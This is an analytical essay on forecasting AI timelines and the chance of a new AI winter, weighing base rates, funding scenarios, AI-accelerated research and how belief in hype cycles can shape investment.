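Counting trials by computation gives recent years more weight. At the growth rates that Sevilla, Heim and colleagues found for notable systems, a year before 2010 contains about 39 trials and a year between 2010 and 2022 about 147, so one recent year counts for nearly four of the winter years. Davidson's more aggressive assumptions are that computation becomes 100 times cheaper by 2036 and someone spends $100 billion on a single system. The 16 years after 2020 would then contain more than a third as many trials as the previous 64 years, compared with a quarter as many if each calendar year counts as one trial.

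The computation estimate is also higher because Davidson gave half the weight to versions with a late starting date. The argument for a late start is that we can learn little from early failures if computers were nowhere near powerful enough to match a brain. Anyone who accepts this argument should ignore most of the failures before about 2000, including those from both supposed winters.

For the calendar-year estimate, the winters hardly matter. If we leave out all 12 conventional winter years, the number of failures drops from 64 to 52, and the chance of human-level AI by 2036 becomes

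Laplace's rule: 1 − 53/69 ≈ 23%, up from 20%

Davidson's starting chance of 1/300: 1 − 351/367 ≈ 4.4%, up from 4.2%

If the starting chance of success is low, several decades of failure are unsurprising, and adding or removing a dozen years changes the estimate little. So even if researchers wasted the winter years, that is little reason to expect human-level AI much sooner. By the same reasoning, 64 years without success is only weak evidence that human-level AI is far away.

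Davidson's overall estimate combines the three kinds of trial and gives some weight to the possibility that human-level AI can never be built. The resulting probability of human-level AI by 2036 is 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), the same combination reaches 10% in about 2044 and doesn't reach 50% until after 2100.

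### What has happened since 2021

Some of Davidson's assumptions went out of date quickly. In the lower of his two spending scenarios, he assumed that the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) put the cost of the leading training runs at $100 million to $1 billion already. Davidson gave the $100 million assumption about half the weight in his computation estimate, so the 15% should now be higher, even without evidence about what the new systems can do.

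Expert forecasts are also earlier than his prior. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that human-level AI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying the two gives a rough chance by 2039 of

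0.8 × 0.25 = 20%

This is more than twice Davidson's 8%, though for a date three years later. The definitions also differ. The institute asked about systems that could outperform strong professionals at most non-physical tasks in their jobs, for up to five times the cost. Davidson required AI to do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost.

Meanwhile, Davidson's calendar-year estimate has fallen. Human-level AI had still not arrived by December 2026, so there have been about 70 failures, and the chance of success in the ten years to the end of 2036 is

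1 − 369/379 ≈ 2.6%

Most of the fall from 4.2% is due to the shorter time left. But it is odd that the estimate fell during six years in which AI systems learned to write software and, as Live Science reported in September 2026, solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. The calculation depends only on whether human-level AI exists, so advances like ChatGPT don't change it. Davidson listed as a weakness that it uses no evidence about how close researchers were.

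A forecaster would have to add that evidence separately. As an illustration, suppose that the progress since 2020 was five times as likely if human-level AI is going to arrive by 2036 as it was if it isn't. Davidson's 8% means odds of 8 to 92, and multiplying them by five gives

(8 × 5) ÷ (8 × 5 + 92) ≈ 30%

The same evidence raises the low end of his range from 1% to only 5%, and the high end from 18% to 52%. The factor of five is made up, and choosing a realistic one requires judging what the recent progress means.

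Other forecasters start with that progress. The model behind *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) uses the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete to estimate how much more computation and algorithmic progress full automation of coding will require. Its forecasts are slightly earlier than those in the previous update. This approach uses much of the evidence that Davidson left out, but it depends on the coding trend continuing and on coding being a good guide to other work.

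The mathematical conjectures in Davidson's reference classes show how a base rate can become outdated. The rate of about 1 in 170 a year came from problems that people were working on without much help from machines. Now that AI can solve famous open problems, that rate is a poor guide to how long the remaining ones will last. Adding more historical conjectures would make the estimate of the old rate more precise, but it wouldn't fix this problem.

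### Biases and corrections

The table lists the main ways these base rates can be biased. Several of the biases have opposite effects, so correcting just one can make an estimate worse.

| Bias | Usual effect | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Very few booms or winters | Either direction, since the choice of rule and each single case can move the estimate a lot | Try several rules and counts, and give the whole range |
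| Using a rate per boom as if it had a deadline | Makes a winter in the next few years look too likely | Use a rate per year, and state the final date |
| Counting winter years as chances for a new winter to begin | Makes a winter look too unlikely | Count only years in which one could have begun |
| Remembering only the booms that ended badly | Makes a winter look too likely | Choose the booms by their size, before looking at how they ended |
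| Losing successes that changed their names | Makes AI techniques look less successful | Trace each technique from a list made at the time |
| Forgetting failures | Makes AI techniques look more successful | Use the same list, and search as hard for the failures |
| Counting ordinary software sold as AI | Makes AI techniques look more successful | Include only what researchers at the time considered an open AI problem |
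| Moving AI work into budgets with other names | Makes a fall in spending look deeper or longer | Follow the same companies and projects through the change |
| Treating every year as an equal attempt at human-level AI | Makes early success look too unlikely when effort is growing fast | Also count researchers and computation |
| Ignoring progress short of human-level AI | Makes human-level AI look too far away when progress is fast, and too close when it is slow | Treat the base rate as a starting point, then adjust for what systems can do |

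## How much weight should a forecaster give these patterns?

Forecasters should give past booms real weight when predicting AI share prices and funding, but much less when predicting what AI systems will be able to do. In a capabilities forecast, an AI winter is most useful as a scenario in which progress slows for a specified period. The effect of that slowdown on the forecast depends on how far away the predicted milestone is and how much progress depends on spending.

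### The case for using them

People inside a boom are badly placed to judge it. Many joined the field because they already expected a lot from it, and some own shares that depend on it. Senator cites two articles on expert systems, from 1985 and 1986, that treated AI scientists as scarce enough to choose among many sponsors. AI conference attendance peaked in 1986 and then fell for about thirteen years. Senator thinks the attitude in those articles probably also put off future sponsors.

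Forecasters can check that confidence against the record of similar cases. Someone impressed by AI companies' revenue growth might put the chance of a crash in their shares at 10%. Greenwood and colleagues found that 54% of steep rises in US industries' share prices were followed by a crash within two years, and that sales growth didn't help identify which ones. An investor who still believes in 10% needs a reason to think AI is different. The same record is also a reason for pessimists to be less confident, because nearly half of those booms didn't crash in that time.

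### The argument over the "outside view"

The case against using the patterns is that there have been only one or two AI winters, historians disagree about when they happened, and nobody can prove which reference class is right. Different choices about the count, dates and reference class are enough to move the estimated chance of a new winter within five years from about 11% to 32%. A forecaster who wants a particular answer can usually find a reference class that supports it.

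Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, once urged people to use the outside view far more. Two years later, *Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021) proposed that they stop using the term. It originally meant reference class forecasting, which has a good record, but people had begun to apply it to many other things, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He thought people were giving these methods credit that only reference class forecasting had earned. He also listed what people call the outside view and what they call the inside view, which means reasoning from the details of the case, and one well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both lists.

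Kokotajlo did not want people to give up any of the methods, only to name the one they were using. He separates a reference class from an analogy, which can rest on fewer cases and looser similarities. By that standard, the AI winters are an analogy. Applying his terms to common arguments about AI makes it easier to see what each is worth:

| Argument | Kokotajlo's term | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
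| Shares crashed after 22 of 41 steep rises in US industries | Reference class forecasting | Estimating the chance of a crash in AI shares |
| Expert systems collapsed, so language models will too | Analogy | Finding risks to check, such as high maintenance costs |
| Test scores have risen steadily, so they will keep rising | Trend extrapolation | Forecasting capabilities over the next year or two |
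| AI researchers are enthusiasts, so add ten years to their dates | Bias correction | Little, unless someone has measured the bias |
| Spending on this scale sounds absurd, so it must stop | Anti-weirdness heuristic | Prompting a closer look at the figures |

One reviewer of the post replied that remembering to take the outside view had often improved their own forecasts, and that people also misuse words like "truth" and "capitalism" but nobody proposes to drop those. Another reader defended the inside/outside distinction as the difference between looking for mechanisms and looking for patterns. The reviewer's milder proposal was to ask people what they mean when they use the term. Kokotajlo called this very sensible but stood by his own proposal. The milder one seems sufficient here, because "On the outside view, a winter is coming" becomes a much weaker claim once the speaker has to add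 that it rests on two cases, one of them disputed.

The lack of cases is a bigger problem for some questions than for others. Kokotajlo thinks the outside view works best when there are many past cases, so he disagrees with someone he quotes who argues that forecasters have to rely on it because nobody has ever seen AI rapidly surpass people. There have been dozens of booms in share prices, but in none of them did the technology do much of the research on its own successor.

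### Is this the 1980s again?

Senator compares the present boom in large language models with the boom in expert systems. In both, one technique came to dominate the field. Senator counted the paper titles at the main American AI conference that mentioned large language models, and found one in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. In the early 1980s, no more than nine titles a year mentioned experts or expert systems, though the conference was far smaller then. Both techniques also capture human knowledge, although language models learn it from unchecked text, while expert systems used hand-written rules. Both booms created demand for specialised hardware.

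Senator's other similarity is weaker. He repeats the claim that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots are failing, although the study behind it implies that about a quarter of pilots of custom tools succeeded.

Today's AI boom differs from that of the 1980s mainly in size, adoption and the market for hardware. Senator reports that companies invested more than $252 billion in AI in 2024, compared with about $1 billion in expert systems in 1985. American prices roughly tripled in between, so the real increase was about 80-fold, though the 2024 figure covers all kinds of AI. Senator also reports that 78% of organisations now use AI for at least one function. Companies made Lisp machines in small numbers, mainly for research laboratories, whereas Nvidia is the most valuable company in the world and its chips work alongside ordinary computing equipment.

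He then describes three ways a boom can end. In "disillusionment", the technology fails to meet inflated expectations, research money dries up and companies shut down their pilots. In "realism", the bubble deflates slowly while people learn what the technology is good for and build it into larger systems. In "explosion", the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world. Senator thinks and hopes that a version of realism is by far the most likely, but he gives no probabilities.

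The three endings overlap. Senator's example of an explosion is the internet, but its investors went through one of the worst crashes in history during its rise. His example of disillusionment is expert systems, but their rules ended up as a component of database software, which fits his description of realism. The labels mix what happens to the money with what happens to the technology, so a forecaster would do better to estimate the two separately.

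It is also hard to tell how far along a boom is. Senator judged after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 that generative AI was "just approaching the peak" of the hype cycle, but Gartner's own chart for that year placed it in the trough.

Senator adds a danger that a forecaster would not infer from the history of expert systems. Companies racing one another might deploy AI without understanding the risks and cause a disaster, and governments might respond with rules so broad that research funding dries up. Because this kind of winter could come from AI being too capable for its safeguards, evidence that the technology works would not make it less likely.

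### What might keep the money coming?

In the 1980s DARPA could end a laboratory's funding by changing its priorities, but no single sponsor has that power today. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. If one of them failed, most of the demand for AI chips would remain.

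Many of today's funders also have profits from other businesses, but those may not be enough. *Dylan Patel* (Patel, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview with the chip-industry analyst, puts capital spending on AI at more than $10 trillion by the end of the decade. The two discussed whether the big technology companies' borrowing could push up interest rates and bankrupt countries that gain little from AI. The more these companies borrow, the more they resemble the telecoms companies of 2000, which had to cut back when lenders lost confidence. Varied and wealthy funders make a sudden collapse less likely, but not impossible.

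Widespread use protects existing products better than it protects research. Suppose a developer earns $100 million from customers, spends $60 million serving them and spends $90 million on research, with investors covering the shortfall of $50 million. If the investors leave and every customer stays, the research budget falls to

$100 million − $60 million = $40 million

which is a cut of 56%. Chatbots could therefore have a billion users during an AI winter.

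The unprecedented difference from earlier cycles is that AI now does some of the work of AI research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. METR spent three months inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Dwarkesh Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) reports that METR found progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

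AI researchers of this kind cost money to run. Patel reports that during the summer of 2026, daily use of coding agents rose from about $1,000 to over $7,000 among the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used AI most. Faster research gives investors a reason to keep paying, but it also costs more. None of the three differences would prevent a fall in funding, and only the last could keep capabilities improving quickly after one.

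### Adding a winter to a forecast

Suppose a milestone is four years away at the present pace, and there is a 20% chance that the pace halves after two years. In that case two years' worth of progress would remain, and it would take four years, so the milestone would arrive after

2 + 2 ÷ 0.5 = 6 years

The mean of the two possibilities is

0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.4 years

The median stays at four years because the milestone still arrives then in 80% of cases. A forecaster who gives only the median would leave out the winter, so it helps to add that there is a 20% chance of waiting longer than five years. Real forecasts spread their probability over many dates, so the median would usually move a little too.

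The 20% should be the chance that an AI winter begins in time multiplied by the chance that it halves the pace. Chess programs and speech recognition kept improving through the second winter, so the chance that a winter halves the pace may be well below 100%. If it were 50%, a 20% chance of a winter would become a 10% chance of a slowdown, and the mean would be 4.2 years.

Distant milestones are much more exposed to a slowdown. In the table, the assumed pace of progress halves after two years, either permanently or for six years, the length usually given for a past AI winter.

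| Wait at the present pace | If the pace halves for good | If it halves for six years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 4 years | 6 years | 6 years |
| 14 years | 26 years | 17 years |

The forecaster also has to specify what is halving. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did in 2022–2025. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Measures of what the models can do have not sped up nearly as much. A forecaster who based the present pace on pretraining loss would expect the milestone far too soon, whether or not a winter comes.

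### How much would a funding cut slow progress?

Cutting investment in half doesn't halve the available computing power, because the chips companies have already bought keep running. Suppose the industry has 100 units of computing power and plans to add another 100 over the next six months. If it buys only half as much as planned, it will still have 150 units, 50% more than it started with.

Whether that counts as a slowdown depends on how research turns computing power into progress. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how countries might verify limits on AI. In its model, quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles the pace of progress, so halving the pace at a given level of capability would take a three-quarters cut in that computing power. If computing power merely stopped growing, progress would continue at its current pace or accelerate, because better models also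 make research more productive.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reach a much gloomier result. They study METR's measure of how long a task AI can handle, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, call the time horizon. In their model new ideas become harder to find, so researchers need ever more computing power to keep improving their algorithms at the same rate. The time horizon's growth rate is then proportional to the growth rate of computing power. In the example above, computing power grows by 50% in six months instead of doubling, so the time horizon's growth rate would eventually fall to

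log 1.5 ÷ log 2 ≈ 58%

of what it was. If computing power stopped growing, so in the end would the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, which imply slower growth from about 2028. An AI that could do month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that could do them 80% of the time would be delayed by seven years. Their starting dates now look too late, since Cotra already expected a time horizon of over 100 hours by the end of 2026. The model also assumes that computing power, rather than researchers, limits new algorithms. They checked one of its predictions on two families of models and found a good fit, but they don't consider that decisive.

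In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms had been the dominant source of new capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most capable in the world. He thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any training run exceeding that figure.

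Money still matters because it buys computing power, which Kaplan also called "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, explains that companies need computing power for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results. A bust could do a lot of harm if it took away researchers' chips, but perhaps little if it only stopped companies from training ever-larger models.

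Other work supports this reading. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less computation each year to reach the same capability, but part of that gain may depend on spending. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Companies can get better data through clever methods or by paying for it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, adds that many new methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so a company that could afford only small runs would miss much of the benefit.

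Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that combines people, AI and chips:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

Labour includes work done by AI. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic probably bought more computing power as its researchers became more productive, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the company's acceleration from 80% to less than half. Under the same formula, halving the computing power used for experiments while keeping labour constant would reduce the pace to

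0.5^0.45 ≈ 73%

of its previous level. If the cut also halved the amount of work that AI could do, and AI did nearly all of it, the pace would fall to about 50%. The exponents are only one forecaster's guess, but a range of 50% to 73% is a reasonable starting point for a scenario in which research loses half its computing power.

### Short and long timelines

In November 2026, Patel changed his forecast and now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI had become extremely good at well-defined mathematical problems, and he thinks most AI research consists of similar problems, because a lab can test whether a new method trains a better model. On his timetable, a bust would have to come within about three years to make a difference.

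Two weeks later Patel hosted a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) says they disagree mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil puts it at 10–20%, because he doubts that AI could keep improving its own software for long on a fixed stock of chips. His median date for full automation is 2040.

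An AI winter could matter much more on Erdil's view, even though his forecast doesn't depend on one. 2040 is about 14 years away, which is long enough for a boom, a bust and a recovery. And if AI can't speed itself up on existing chips, progress has to come partly from buying more chips, which investors can stop paying for. A forecaster who shares his view should put far more effort into assessing the chance of a bust than one who shares Patel's.

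People who expect rapid progress tend to discuss a different kind of slowdown, a deliberate one. Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control of AI within a couple of years unless someone substantially slows the companies down. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wants to pause algorithmic progress at the frontier until security and alignment are ready. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Such slowdowns would be chosen while plenty of money was still available, so forecasters can't use the history of AI winters to judge how likely they are and need to estimate them separately.

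A trough in Gartner's sense could happen even on the shortest timelines. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a reader who used AI at work every day objected that it was achieving nothing like what Patel described. Patel agreed that today's models are less productive because they can't learn on the job as people do. If he is also right about research, companies could be disappointed with their AI tools in the same year that AI researchers see the fastest progress in the field's history.

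### When funders believe in the curve

Belief in the hype cycle may help to produce it. For example, a start-up might need $10 million to finish a product and have ten funders each planning to contribute $1 million. If three of them see a chart that puts the technology just past its peak and decide to wait for the trough, the other seven can't fund the work alone, so they withdraw too. The company closes, newspapers report another failure, and the technology enters the trough, although nobody has learned anything new about whether it works.

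Belief in the cycle could also make it less extreme, because investors who expect a crash may refuse to pay peak prices and those who expect a recovery may buy during the trough. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether each funder needs the others to keep investing. An investor can buy cheap shares alone, but a laboratory that loses half its sponsors may have to close even if the rest stay.

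AI's history has at least one episode of this kind, if Lam was right that Lighthill's report swayed funders who had never read it. Senator assumes a similar mechanism in reverse in his first lesson from the 1980s, where he urges researchers to make measured claims so that sponsors won't be disappointed later.

No one seems to have measured how much the hype cycle itself influences funding. A researcher could check whether investment fell soon after Gartner moved a technology past the peak, and whether it fell less for similar technologies that Gartner left off its charts. The comparison would be imperfect, because Gartner picks technologies that people are already talking about. Until someone does this, a forecaster should be careful about treating every past trough as independent evidence for the next one, since some may have happened partly because funders expected them.

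A forecast is most likely to change the outcome it predicts when its readers control a lot of money. A government might commission a forecast, read that AI funding will probably fall by 30%, and cut its own programme to avoid being the last funder. The forecast could then come true because the government believed it. Forecasters in this position should state what they assume the reader will do, and ideally give one figure for funding if the programme continues and another if it doesn't.
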